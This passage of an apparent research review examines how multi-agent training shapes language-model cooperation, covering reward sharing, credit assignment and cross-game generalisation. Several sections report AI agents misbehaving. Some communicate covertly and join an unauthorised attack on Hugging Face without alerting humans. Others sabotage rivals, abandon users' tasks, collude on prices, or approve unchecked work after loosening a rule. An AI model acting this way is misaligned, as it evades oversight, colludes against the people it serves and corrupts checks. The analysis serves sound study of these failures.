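The benefit of working as a team was mostly speed. On an advanced mathematical proof benchmark, the full organisation scored 39.0% and a single agent scored 23.8%. But a single agent made to write as much text as the organisation recovered about four fifths of the organisation's gains across benchmarks. Eight agents working separately, with the model choosing the best answer, came within a point of the organisation on average. The organisation took about a third as long as the single agent. On some coding tests it did worse than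 one agent working normally, scoring 41.6% on Terminal-Bench compared with the agent's 48.3%.

It is hard to tell whether any of the specialists were idle. On long tasks, the amount of code grew roughly with the number of specialists raised to the power 0.41, so eight specialists wrote about 2.3 times as much as one. Free-riding could explain this, but so could the share of time spent on coordination, which rose from 12% with one specialist to 30% with eight. Many tasks also had fixed specifications, which left little for extra agents to do. On open-ended tasks the exponent was 0.66, so eight specialists wrote about four times as much code as one. If the chief executive contributed a fixed amount of code, total output would also grow more slowly with the number of specialists on both kinds of task.

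The rise in offers of help also does not by itself show that agents value their teammates' success for its own sake. Under a shared reward, a teammate's progress raises an agent's reward as much as the agent's own progress does, so an agent that values only its own reward would help too.

### Rewarding informative messages

Teams of language models often fail because an agent doesn't tell its teammates something they need to know. A reward for the final result gives little guidance about which message would have helped. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* found that only two of the 84 entries it collected attached a reward signal to individual messages. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, present CoSIR, a method that rewards individual messages in a game simple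 enough that each message's value can be calculated.

Two to four agents have to choose the best of four options, each rated poor, average or good on five attributes. Every agent sees only part of the table. From what an agent knows, a program calculates the probability P that it should assign to the correct option, and the team's surprisal is

Φ = −Σ log₂ Pᵢ, summed over all agents i

An agent's reward for a message is the amount by which the message lowers Φ. If a rating raises the correct option's probability from 1/4 to 1/2 for each of two listeners, the agent earns 2 bits. Repeating a rating that everyone knows earns nothing. Agents get credit only for ratings they have seen or heard from someone else, so a lucky guess also earns nothing, and inventing a rating is penalised. A truthful rating that temporarily makes the correct option look worse is not penalised, so agents don't learn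 to hide awkward facts. Agents also earn credit for questions, according to how much a truthful answer would help, and further rewards encourage them to use what they hear.

Chen and colleagues trained three models by self-play and tested them on seven collaborative tasks absent from training. They also trained a version in the same game that was rewarded only for the team's final result. These are the average scores across the seven tasks:

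| Model | Before training | Rewarded for the result | CoSIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50.4 | 52.0 | 54.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 47.6 | 47.8 | 51.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B-it | 29.7 | 30.2 | 33.7 |

CoSIR improved every model's score on every task, while training on the shared result alone helped much less. The message rewards may not explain the whole difference, because CoSIR also scores the agents' private answers and calculations.

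The models' behaviour changed modestly in the expected direction. In one test, Qwen3-8B agents disclosed 74.3% of their private facts, up from 68.5%. Across the three models, an agent ignored a teammate's input in 22.8% of conversations, down from 26.3%. Withholding did not improve: a judge found agents withholding information in 18.5% of conversations before training and 18.7% after.

The skill of sharing and using information transferred from a table of ratings to tasks in ordinary language. But all the agents in the training game scored best when the same option won, so a model with this training might still conceal facts in a negotiation, where disclosure can lower its score.

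### What a subagent is paid for

Moonshot trains only the orchestrator in its agent swarm, with temporary bonuses for creating subagents and for the subtasks they finish. *Kimi K2.5* explains that the first bonus counters the orchestrator's tendency to do everything itself, which Moonshot calls serial collapse. The second is meant to stop it from collecting the first bonus by creating many subagents with no useful work to do.

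Moonshot also limited attempts by their critical steps, which count only the slowest subagent at each stage:

critical steps = Σ (orchestrator's steps + longest subagent's steps), summed over all stages

If three subagents take 10, 12 and 30 steps after one step by the orchestrator, the stage counts as 31 steps. Dividing the same 52 steps as evenly as possible would lower the count to 19. A fourth subagent helps only if it shortens the longest job. Moonshot trains the swarm in its later model K2.6 the same way. According to Kimi's *Agent Swarm Capabilities*, K2.6 can direct up to 300 subagents.

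The frozen subagents receive no reward, so training the orchestrator can't make them lazy or competitive, or make them better teammates. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) points out a further problem. If a developer releases the updated model in both roles, the orchestrator has to work with the new version after learning to brief an older one.

*From Delegation to Coordination* therefore trains both roles together. The orchestrator's reward depends on the final answer, while a separate judge scores how much each subagent's report contributed. The judge isn't shown the final response or told whether it was correct, so a useful report can earn credit even if the orchestrator ignored it and got the answer wrong.

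Such a score reduces noise, but it also changes the subagent's incentives. Suppose an orchestrator asks when a company opened its Paris office, and the subagent finds that the company never had one. If the subagent's reward is the orchestrator's final result, it does best by reporting the mistake, because a correct premise improves the answer. If it is scored separately for completing the request, a plausible date may score higher. Having a judge score usefulness falls between these cases, since a good judge would reward the correction but a careless one might prefer the date.

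In game theory, a subagent rewarded for the final result has a common payoff with its orchestrator. A subagent rewarded for its own score has a mixed-motive relationship with the orchestrator, even if their interests usually align. If several subagents compete for the highest score, they also lose their reason to help one another. Scoring a subagent separately gives it clearer feedback about its work, but the developer risks training it to satisfy the judge that assigns the score rather than the orchestrator.

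### Conventions that strangers don't share

Even a team with perfect credit assignment may depend on private conventions, like those of the two models described earlier that settled separately on left and right. Competitive self-play tends to break up such habits, because an opponent can exploit any predictable move. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) explain in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* that in a common-payoff game, once both partners have found a method that works, neither gains by trying anything else.

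The card game Hanabi became an early test of this problem. Players may give only a few kinds of hint about one another's cards, so partners benefit from agreeing on extra meanings. One pair might learn that a hint about red means "play your newest card", while another learns that it means "discard it". Each pair can score well together but fail when the players swap partners. In 2020, Hu and colleagues introduced the term "zero-shot coordination" for playing well with a separately trained partner at the first meeting.

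Researchers then turned to Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup in a cramped kitchen. The usual way to prepare agents for unfamiliar partners was to vary their training partners. Fictitious Co-Play, for instance, trains an agent with many self-play agents saved at different stages of training. This helps, but almost all the work used the same five kitchens.

Jha and colleagues kept a single self-play partner and varied the kitchen instead. They first tested this in a small grid world, where two agents earn points by standing on different green squares. When the squares never moved, self-play agents learned fixed routes that clashed with those of other pairs. Agents trained with varied partners learned to take whichever square was free, but failed when the squares moved. Agents trained with randomly placed squares did well in both cases. On the original grid,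 which they had never seen, they scored 0.931 with new partners, compared with 0.955 for an ideal partner.

Jha and colleagues built a generator that can produce about 10¹⁷ solvable Overcooked kitchens, and excluded the five standard ones from training. Agents trained on the generated kitchens coordinated better with unfamiliar partners in those five than agents that had trained in them. In 100 other new kitchens, agents trained with Fictitious Co-Play or E3T (a leading method that adds randomness to the partner's moves) scored zero. Further training in one kitchen improved an agent's results there but worsened them in unfamiliar kitchens.

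The results were more mixed when eighty people played with the agents in two of the standard kitchens. The agents trained on varied kitchens scored higher than Fictitious Co-Play but lower than E3T, which was trained in those two kitchens. Participants nevertheless rated the agents trained on varied kitchens as more adaptable and less frustrating, and these agents bumped into people less often. Jha and colleagues suggest that avoiding collisions is a norm that works in nearly any kitchen.

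Varied environments probably help because they make arbitrary habits unreliable. "Always go up" fails when the goal moves, but strangers can also discover a rule like "take the square nearest to you." A bare choice between left and right offers no such rule, so varying the surroundings wouldn't help. The benefit may also be specific to shared payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemmas of Weis and colleagues, varied partners mattered because an agent had to learn whether its partner would retaliate. In Overcooked, an agent knows its partner's aims and is uncertain only about the partner's methods.

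Language models start with many shared conventions because they learned to write from human text. Training can still replace these conventions, as it did in Deal or No Deal when two copies learned to write down each other's items. Avalon's benchmark organisations and CoSIR's test teams both consisted of copies of one model, so their scores are weak evidence of how well the same agents would work with another company's model or with people.

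### Helping at a cost

A shared reward trains agents to coordinate, but it does not by itself test whether they would cooperate when doing so would leave them worse off. During training, whatever benefits the team benefits each agent equally, so a selfish agent and a generous one earn the same reward, as in the earlier coordination game.

Malenfant's game separates the two by making the helper alone give up 0.45, which is the 0.10 fee plus the 0.35 it could have earned on its own question. In the version with scripted partners, finding the partner's unsafe option raises the pair's team bonus from 0 to 1. The pair therefore gains more than the helper gives up, however they divide the bonus, but a helper with a small share still loses by helping. If each agent earned the pair's total instead, helping would always increase the helper's own earnings, so it would not be evidence of the helper's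 motive.

Fable 5 helped in nearly all the unprofitable cases in that version. When both agents made their own decisions, however, it helped 55.6% of the time when the fee was zero and 5.6% when the fee was 0.15, so its generosity in one version of the game was a poor guide to its behaviour in another.

You can't tell from the team's score whether anyone helped, either. When Malenfant optimised prompts for Claude Opus 4.8 three times, all three prompts brought team success to 100%. With one prompt, the agents paid for information at every opportunity, but with the other two they almost never did. They relied instead on a pattern Malenfant had deliberately built into the game, the same one that had made help unnecessary for Muse Spark. When he removed the pattern, only the prompt that had led agents to pay for information still worked. He then developed an optimisation method that credits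 paying for information only if it improves the result in every hidden version of an identical-looking task. With prompts found this way, agents from all five models tested kept paying to help whether or not the pattern was present.

Zarov and colleagues looked for a wider disposition by testing Avalon on social dilemmas at several points in its training. In a public goods game, contributions to the common pot rose from about half of the available money at step 50 to 81% at step 100. They fell to 31% at step 150 and returned to about half by the end. When agents could punish one another, contributions stayed between 94% and 97% throughout.

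They also ran a stag hunt with eight agents. Hunting a stag gives the largest reward if at least six agents join in, while hunting a hare gives a smaller, guaranteed reward. The share of agents choosing the stag fell from 98% to 56% during training. In their reasoning, the agents mentioned the safety of the guaranteed reward more often but didn't become more openly selfish. This looks more like declining trust than unwillingness to make a sacrifice, because an agent that hunts the stag sacrifices nothing if enough others join.

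Another scenario required a much greater sacrifice: two of eight crew members had to leave a shelter, to almost certain death, before the air ran out. Up to step 190, enough agents left in time in all 270 runs. At step 200, the crew failed in 2 of 30 runs. In both, the agents drew lots, but most of those chosen declined to leave.

Avalon trained in teams where every agent received the same reward, yet its cooperation became less reliable in games that relied on trust. Shared rewards may not be the cause, because Zarov and colleagues did not train a comparable model to work alone.

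## Shared rewards and cooperation outside the assigned team

A model that learns to work in a team may also cooperate with agents that its developer meant to keep separate from it. Avalon's social dilemmas don't test this, because the group in each one was set in advance. The main evidence comes from OpenAI, which reviewed its training records in the summer of 2026 and found agents that had contacted one another without permission.

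### Unrequested communication in OpenAI's training

OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 describes rare cases in which agents without the official collaboration tool found ways to communicate during training. Typically, an agent left a note in shared storage, often as a memory aid. Another agent found the note, inferred that others were present and began using the same place to contact them. In an invented example that OpenAI calls typical, an agent posts its answer to one test question and asks for the answer to another.

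OpenAI believes that the agents' unauthorised communication began as generalisation from multi-agent training, where collaboration is beneficial, and that further training reinforced it. OpenAI searched the agents' written reasoning from one training run to find out how common it was. The overall rate stayed roughly constant during the run, but the rate of more serious forms, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply.

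Training seems to have made a rare behaviour more effective because that behaviour raised scores. If training had just made the model more inclined to contact others, the overall rate should have risen too, but it stayed flat. OpenAI has not published a comparison with a run that had no multi-agent training, so its account of the behaviour's origin is an informed but untested judgement.

Individual rewards could explain part of the reinforcement. An agent that finds an answer in another agent's notes and submits it scores higher, so training makes reading such notes more likely. Writing them is harder to explain, because the higher score goes to the reader. Under GRPO, if the reader is another attempt at the same problem, its higher score also raises the group's average and so lowers the writer's advantage. But an agent that leaves notes for its own later use benefits from them directly,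 and an agent that trades answers gets other answers in return. A general tendency to look for other agents might also lead to both reading and writing, in which case rewarding reading would strengthen both.

### How summed rewards could teach sacrifice

In July 2026, agents in separate OpenAI tests cooperated without permission in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Some risked failing their own tasks to help the group. Reinforcement learning should make actions that lower an agent's reward rarer, so this behavior is harder to explain than the sharing of answers.

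A September 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong suggested a possible explanation, which was that OpenAI had trained groups of agents that could talk to one another and each had to submit their own answer, and had rewarded every agent with the sum of the group's scores. Under that reward, an agent earns more by failing its own task whenever doing so raises the others' combined score by more than it lowers its own.

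OpenAI has not confirmed that it used summed rewards. It has said that it trains agents to communicate when they work on the same task, but not how it divides the reward among them. The outside investigators who studied the incident did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, and OpenAI removed some details about the main model's training from their report.

In a hypothetical example, five agents each work on their own hard problem with a 10% chance of solving it, and a correct answer scores 1. One agent can abandon its problem to run an experiment whose result would raise the other four agents' chances to 20% each.

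| | Experimenter's expected score | Other four agents together | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All five work on their own problems** | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| **One agent runs the experiment** | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

With individual rewards, the experimenter loses 0.1 on average, so training discourages the experiment. With summed rewards, it gains 0.3 and training encourages the experiment. More generally, suppose that helping lowers an agent's expected score by c and raises that of each of the other n − 1 agents by g. With a reward-sharing weight of w on each of the others, helping pays when

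w × (n − 1) × g > c

In the example, this means that w has to exceed 1/4, so even partial sharing could teach an agent to sacrifice its score.

Sacrifice lowers the group's expected total reward when the problems are easy. If each agent has a 90% chance of success and the experiment would raise the others' chances to 95%, the others gain 0.2 expected successes in total, while the agent that runs the experiment loses 0.9. The hypothesis therefore predicts sacrifice mainly on hard tasks. This fits the incident. According to OpenAI, 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from the 22% that no OpenAI model had ever solved. But a stuck agent has more reason to look for help however it was trained, so the figure is only weak support for the hypothesis.

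Ordinary subagent training would not teach this lesson directly, because a subagent that submits no answer of its own has no score to give up. The hypothesis also requires the habit to carry over to tests where each agent has a separate score and sacrificing it earns nothing. According to the essay, this happens because models repeat what worked in training without working out whether it still pays off. That is difficult to reconcile with the fact that OpenAI also found many of the agents reasoning explicitly about how the grader would score them. A pure reward-seeker that understood the scoring would have protected its own score. The model would need to have learned both to seek reward and to help its peers by habit, which is possible but makes the explanation less simple.

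Supporters of the hypothesis also point out that OpenAI has used team rewards before, for instance in its Dota 2 system. That system used a small network that learned only one game, so it is weak evidence of how OpenAI trains language models now.

### Other reasons to help at a cost

The best evidence on the agents' motives comes from Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third at Redwood Research. They studied about 1,300 transcripts and had an AI model label the motives that 100 agents expressed when they joined the attack. The model labelled 97 agents as wanting information about the grader, 25 as following an assignment from another agent, and 21 as wanting to help their peers or return a favour; an agent could have more than one label. The investigators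 did not have time to check the labels carefully, and an agent's written reasoning may not reveal everything that influenced it.

The behavior of the 97 agents supports the simplest alternative, that they had a shared interest in beating the same grader. Anything one agent learned about the grader could help them all, so even a selfish agent might contribute if it expected others to do the same. But selfish agents should also have tried to benefit from others' work without contributing, and Wijk and colleagues did not notice any doing so. Some agents also helped when they could see no benefit to their own task. However, several of those that took the greatest risks believed they had already lost their chance of passing. They had little to lose by helping (c was close to zero), so even slight concern for the others would have made it worthwhile.

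Another possibility is that subagents learn obedience. Some developers reward subagents for their orchestrator's result, so a subagent can earn its reward by doing what another agent tells it, without understanding how the work fits into the whole. It might later obey a message from a stranger too. OpenAI describes an agent that paused because it doubted whether it had permission, then continued once another agent told it to go ahead. OpenAI is now training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions. But obedience doesn't explain why some agents volunteered for risky experiments that nobody had yet assigned. It also doesn't explain why an agent that still had a score to lose called off its own experiment after judging that the risk to its task outweighed what the experiment might reveal.

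Agreeableness could produce similar behaviour without any multi-agent training. Developers train assistants to help the people they talk to, and a model may also help any agent that asks for something. The model may also be imitating people. Its training text includes forums where strangers solve each other's problems and stories in which one team member makes a sacrifice for the rest. An agent that discovers a group of peers with a common problem may behave as the people in those texts do.

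Wijk and colleagues mention that agents from other companies have also set up improvised message boards. OpenAI's rewards alone are therefore less likely to explain the behavior, although other companies may train their models in similar ways. Some agents in the July incident refused to take part because they considered it wrong, so whatever made the others cooperate did not have that effect on every agent.

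### An experiment to tell the explanations apart

These explanations predict different behaviour in a simple test. Suppose an agent works on a set of puzzles, knows that its score is separate from everyone else's, and can talk to other agents. The agent always loses points when it helps a peer.

| Explanation | A peer asks for help that would gain it almost nothing | Nobody asks, but help would gain peers a lot | The model has had no multi-agent training |
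|---|---|---|---|
| Summed rewards | Declines | Helps | Rarely gives up points |
| Obedience learned by subagents | Helps | Keeps to its own task | Gives up fewer points |
| Agreeableness | Helps, especially if the request is friendly | Rarely helps | Behaves the same |
| Human examples | Helps if the peer seems like a teammate | Helps if the peers seem like teammates | Behaves the same |
| Shared interest | Declines | Helps only if it expects a larger gain in return | Behaves the same |

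To test the role of training, researchers could train four copies of one model on the same problems. One copy would work alone. Two would work in groups with a communication tool, one rewarded for its own score and the other for the group's total. The last would work as a subagent, scored only on its orchestrator's result. If training on summed rewards makes models more willing to sacrifice, the copy rewarded for the group's total should give up more points in the test than the copy rewarded for its own score, even though both had equal practice at communicating. If obedience is the cause, the subagent copy should be the most willing to carry out pointless requests.

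If the copy that worked alone sacrifices as much as the others, the cause is probably earlier training or the test's incentives. Researchers could then rule out shared interest by ensuring that the helper gains nothing in return. They could also test the model before and after it was trained as a helpful assistant. Sacrifice that comes from agreeableness should appear mostly after that training, while sacrifice copied from human text should already appear before it.

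Avalon is the closest public equivalent of the copy trained on the group's total, since Zarov and colleagues add up the rewards of every agent in an organisation. Its specialists offered to help each other more often as training went on, but they were assigned teammates. Zarov and colleagues also tested whether agents would report wrongdoing to people outside the group, using scenarios about a takeover, a cyberattack and a falsified safety report. At every stage of training, the agents almost always refused to take part in the wrongdoing. But they became less likely to alert humans in the takeover and cyberattack scenarios, and in the safety-report scenario their reporting fell before recovering.

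Zarov and colleagues call this insularity and suspect that it developed because training never rewarded agents for reporting to anyone outside. Loyalty to the group would produce the same decline, and their experiments cannot distinguish between the two causes. They also cannot show that the summed reward was responsible, because they had no comparable model trained on individual rewards. OpenAI's agents were similarly reluctant to involve people. Wijk and colleagues found three to six agents that considered alerting a human or reporting the activity outside the group, but none that did either.

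### Claude agents in conflict and in a market

Some supporters of the summed-reward hypothesis consider the Claude agents in Anthropic's August 2026 experiments less cooperative than OpenAI's agents. But the two groups of agents had such different incentives that the comparison reveals little about how either company trains its models.

| Setting | How the agents' interests were related | What the agents did |
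|---|---|---|
| Claude agents moving software to different languages | Only one could complete its instructions | Sabotaged each other, then often agreed a truce |
| Claude agents selling identical goods | All gained from high prices, but each could gain by undercutting the rest | Colluded on price |
| OpenAI agents in separate tests | One could pass without making another fail | Shared information and divided up work |

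Even agents that cared only about their own goals would have reason to fight in the software experiment and share information in OpenAI's tests. They would also have reason to collude in the market if they expected the game to continue. Anthropic does not describe how it rewarded its models in multi-agent training, if it used any, so neither experiment shows the effect of a training reward.

The software experiment shows that agents can cooperate at the expense of the people they work for. The agents tended to stop fighting once they realised that the others were following conflicting instructions and had no hostile intent. Some apologised in writing, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to intervene. In several runs with Mythos 5, the agents instead held a contest to see which language performed best, and the losers gave up the task their users had set them. One agent looked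 for a measure that would seem neutral to its rivals but would probably favour its own language. The losers' concessions ended the conflict, but nobody had authorised the agents to settle the question themselves.

In the market, one seller used the private channel in the first round to argue that a price war would hurt them all. Sellers without a private channel could still see and match one another's prices. Another of Anthropic's experiments shows that a common interest is not always enough to produce cooperation. Agents managing jobs on a system with limited capacity would all have done better by holding back, but they had no means of coordinating and flooded it with requests. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117.

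### When approving unchecked work pays

A reward for correct results can also lead agents to collude. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a game in which two agents each solve a task and then accept or reject the other's solution. Under the rules, an agent may accept only if it has received the complete log of the other's work. But the logs are usually 3,000 to 17,000 characters long, and the agents can exchange only about 1,000, so an agent that follows the rules has to reject every time.

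The game scores a verdict by whether the work was correct. If the other agent is right with probability p, accepting earns 10p points on average and rejecting earns 10(1 − p), so accepting without evidence earns more than rejecting whenever p is above one half. The agents solved about 87% of their tasks, so accepting earned 8.7 points on average and rejecting 1.3. Each agent receives the total for both verdicts, which makes this a common-payoff game in which neither agent gains at the other's expense. But accepting without evidence leaves anyone who relies on the check unprotected from errors.

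Luo and colleagues also show why penalising mistakes is an unreliable remedy. Suppose that a correct verdict earns +1 and a wrong one −1, with an extra penalty λ for accepting faulty work. Accepting without evidence still earns more on average if

λ < (4p − 2)/(1 − p)

When p is 0.87, the penalty must exceed about 11 to make rejection worthwhile. The threshold rises to 36 when p is 0.95 and to 196 when p is 0.99. A penalty that works for today's agents may stop working as they become more competent, because an unchecked acceptance is then less likely to go wrong.

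Luo and colleagues solve this by making the reward depend on the evidence behind a verdict. An agent that has the complete log earns +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. Without the log, it earns 0 for rejecting and −1 for accepting, even if the work is correct. Rejecting without the log is therefore better than accepting for any value of p, and an agent can still earn more by obtaining the log when the channel allows it. They also reward the agents separately for solving their own tasks. A variant trained without this reward solved fewer of them.

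They trained Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, on 192 interactions of six episodes each and tested it on new sequences of ten episodes. The share of episodes in which both agents accepted without the log fell from 65.0% to 1.0%, while task success barely changed, at 86.5% compared with 87.0%. In a version of the game where the log could be sent, the trained model accepted 92.3% of the time once the log had arrived, about as often as the untrained model, so it had not simply learned to reject everything. With an untrained partner, it accepted without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts, compared with 72.5% for an untrained agent in the same position.

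The original collusion built up in the agents' memories over the ten episodes, not through training on this game. The untrained agents followed the rule at first, but after repeatedly being told that their rejections were wrong, they wrote themselves notes that loosened it. In an earlier study of the same game, all ten models, which came from several developers, colluded in between 14% and 85% of episodes. Luo and colleagues' calculation implies that training on the game's own score would reinforce this behaviour, but they did not train a model that way. An agent loses no points by colluding in this game, so the results cannot explain why some of OpenAI's agents were willing to lose points for others.

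## Which traits last across games, partners and later training

To find out whether a trait outlasts the game that taught it, researchers can change the game one feature at a time: its payoffs, the names of its actions, the size of the stakes, the partner or the number of rounds. They can then train the model on something else and test it again. Each test needs an untrained copy of the same model for comparison, because a new setting may itself make cooperation more or less likely. The share of the training effect that carries over is

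(trained rate − untrained rate, in the new setting) / (trained rate − untrained rate, in the training game)

Suppose a model cooperates 80% of the time in its training game and an untrained copy cooperates 40% of the time. If the rates are 55% and 45% after the actions are renamed, the difference has fallen from 40 percentage points to 10, so a quarter of the effect has carried over.

Few studies include an untrained copy of the model for comparison. Most take finished models, whose multi-agent training (if any) is unknown, and vary the game they play. These tests show how easily a model's cooperation breaks down, and so how little we can infer from one cooperative score. They can't show which payoff rule, if any, produced the cooperation.

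### New names for the same actions

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, had four open models play 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against their own copies, choosing each action without reasoning first. They then removed the cues that might identify the game. These are the rates of cooperation:

| Version of the game | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen2.5 72B |
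|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named as the prisoner's dilemma | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Neutral task, same payoffs | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Neutral task, payoffs doubled plus 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| "Cooperate" and "Defect" renamed "Circle" and "Square" | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

The three larger models kept cooperating when the game's name was removed and its payoffs changed, but not when the names of the actions were removed. In six further dilemmas with random payoffs and neutral names, these models cooperated between 0% and 39% of the time. The smallest model seems to have relied on a different cue, since it defected when it could recognise the prisoner's dilemma and cooperated far more when the same payoffs were presented as a neutral task.

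Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also measured which action the 8-billion-parameter model's internal state favoured after each of its 32 layers. It favoured defecting through the first 24 layers. The probability of cooperating then climbed to 95% near the end, before falling to 39% in the last layer. With the labels "Circle" and "Square", there was no late climb. By fixing the strength of one pattern of activity in one layer, the researchers could move the probability of cooperating anywhere from 0% to 92.5%, though they showed this only in the smallest model. According to their comparison with base models, the late shift towards cooperation exists before instruction tuning, which suggests that models learn it from ordinary text.

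Training can also teach cooperation that depends less on an action's label. *The Memory Curse* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that was fine-tuned on forward-looking reasoning in a public goods game and then cooperated in two games it had not trained on, the prisoner's dilemma and the traveller's dilemma. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each claim an amount of money and the lower claimant gets a bonus, so each has a reason to undercut the other. The cooperative action always had the same label in training but a different one in the traveller's dilemma, and the prisoner's dilemma used labels that never appeared in training, so the model could not succeed by repeating a word. This is a harder test than the one Tennant and colleagues' models failed when the two action names swapped meanings. But the Mistral model learned from examples of reasoning, so its cooperation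 is not evidence of what a payoff rule teaches.

### The same dilemma at different stakes

Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number leaves a game's equilibria and best replies unchanged, so an agent that cares only about the stated payoffs should play the same way for pennies as for thousands of pounds. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, using five commercial models, five languages and ten scales from 0.01 to 1,000. Each model played ten-round prisoner's dilemmas against itself, 10,000 games in all. The prompt presented the game as a police interrogation, named the actions Option A and Option B, and gave each player a one-line cooperative or selfish persona.

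| Model | Lowest and highest cooperation across the ten scales | Effect of the cooperative persona when no payoff exceeds 1 | Effect at larger stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% to 45% | −22 points | +21 points |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% to 68% | −14 points | +2 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% to 87% | −46 points | +22 points |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% to 49% | −91 points | −68 points |
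| Grok 4.20 | 27% to 91% | −44 points | −30 points |

Every model's cooperation changed with the size of the stakes, but not in the same direction. Grok mostly defected at the smallest stakes and mostly cooperated at ordinary ones, while Qwen became slightly less cooperative as stakes rose. The average across the five models varied by only 15 points because these changes partly cancelled out.

When no payoff exceeded 1, all five models cooperated more under the selfish persona than under the cooperative one, and Qwen and Grok did so at every payoff scale. In the game's police setting, a "cooperative" suspect might be one who helps the interrogators. That could explain the result, but not why the effect reversed for Claude and Gemini at larger stakes. A developer who tested a persona at one scale could easily be wrong about whether it raises or lowers cooperation at another.

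The language of the prompt also changed how strongly each model reacted to the stakes, by a factor of about two. Han and colleagues do not attribute this to language alone. The Arabic and Chinese prompts, unlike the others, listed penalties but told the players to maximise a reward.

In Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's experiment, by contrast, the larger models barely reacted to new payoffs. The experiment used different models and a much smaller change of scale, but the action names may matter too. A model may give the numbers little weight when it sees the word "Cooperate", and more when it chooses between Option A and Option B, because those names give it fewer other cues.

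### Unfamiliar partners and settings

Researchers working with small networks had made play with unfamiliar partners a standard test before language models came to dominate the field. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) provides more than 50 simulated environments and more than 250 test scenarios. Agents train with each other in an environment and then meet bots they have never seen. The trained agents are sometimes the majority and sometimes visitors to an established group.

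Agapiou and colleagues also varied the payoff rule, training some agents on their own reward and others on the group's average. The agents with shared rewards did worse overall, partly because of the credit problems that make agents idle, but they did better in several social dilemmas. In Clean Up, where some players have to stop collecting apples to clean a river, only agents trained on shared rewards did significantly better than random play. They also did best in versions of the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. This is rare evidence that a payoff rule used in training still matters when the partners change. However, the environment stayed the same, and the score measured what the trained agents earned rather than how they treated their new partners.

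The scores can also mislead because Agapiou and colleagues scaled them so that random play usually scored near 0. In the game Coins, random play did so badly that every trained agent looked successful, though none had learned to cooperate. In one cooking scenario, the random agent beat all the trained ones because it stayed out of the way of competent bots.

The Concordia contest at the 2024 NeurIPS conference extended this kind of test to language. Agents had to haggle over fruit, organise a strike, agree on a pub, form an alliance between villages and play mini-games on a reality show. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average agent scored 0.43 on a scale where 1 is the theoretical maximum. Only five of the 25 teams' entries clearly beat a simple "rational agent"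 baseline. Scores fell by 10 to 20 points in scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation or discouraging antisocial behaviour.

Several entrants said their agents scored markedly higher in the scenarios available during development than in the 14 held back for the final test. This looks like overfitting, although the teams did no training and could change only the prompts and code around the model. Every entry used Gemma 2, a small model from 2024 with 9 billion parameters, so the low scores reflect the model's limits as well as the difficulty of the test.

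*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used stronger models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. It tested every combination of six models in four social dilemmas, each under several sets of rules intended to make cooperation worthwhile. On the scale below, 0% is what players earn if everyone defects and 100% is what they earn if everyone cooperates.

| Rules | Average payoff |
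|---|---|
| One round only | 7% |
| Repeated rounds with the same partner | 59% |
| New partner each round, who can see the player's recent actions | 32% |
| As above, and can also see how earlier partners had behaved | 23% |
| A mediator plays for anyone who delegates to it | 70% |
| Binding agreements to pay each other for particular actions | 80% |

In single-round games, all the models except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. Repeating the game restored much of the cooperation, but far less when partners changed, even though new partners could see a player's record. In games with changing partners, models cooperated less with a player who had just cooperated than with one who had no record, the opposite of what an agent with a settled inclination to return favours would do.

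The models' written reasoning mostly cited their own payoff, even when they cooperated. But Tewolde and colleagues had told every model to maximise its own points, so a generous model that follows instructions would also defect in a single round. The results show that these models can recognise when cooperating would earn them more points, but not how they would act without that instruction.

In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), human cooperation also fell when partners were shuffled, from 56.1% with a fixed partner to 28.5%. Falcon, Gemma and Qwen models stayed highly cooperative either way, and Llama and Phi cooperated more with shuffled partners. A model can therefore have a high average rate of cooperation without responding to who its partner is. Other models do respond. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos paired their three constant cooperators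 with the small model that defects, both sides ended up defecting in nearly every round.

The clearest example of cooperation carrying over to a new setting comes from a model trained to imitate cooperative arguments. In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on arguments for cooperating that a larger model, Kimi K2, had produced in a team version of the prisoner's dilemma. They then placed 100 copies in Sugarscape, a simulated world where agents starve unless they trade sugar and spice. Each agent could break a deal after agreeing to it, and its prompt described it as an exploiter. The trained agents completed trades in 91.5% of encounters, compared with 21.6% for untrained agents, and 85% of the trained agents avoided starvation, compared with 13% of the untrained ones.

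Unlike most studies, this experiment compared the trained agents with an untrained copy of the model, so the fine-tuning almost certainly caused the difference. However, the training data contained no arguments for retaliation, and the trained agents traded only with each other. The same habits might have made them easy to cheat if they had traded with untrained agents that exploit others.

### Longer games and longer memories

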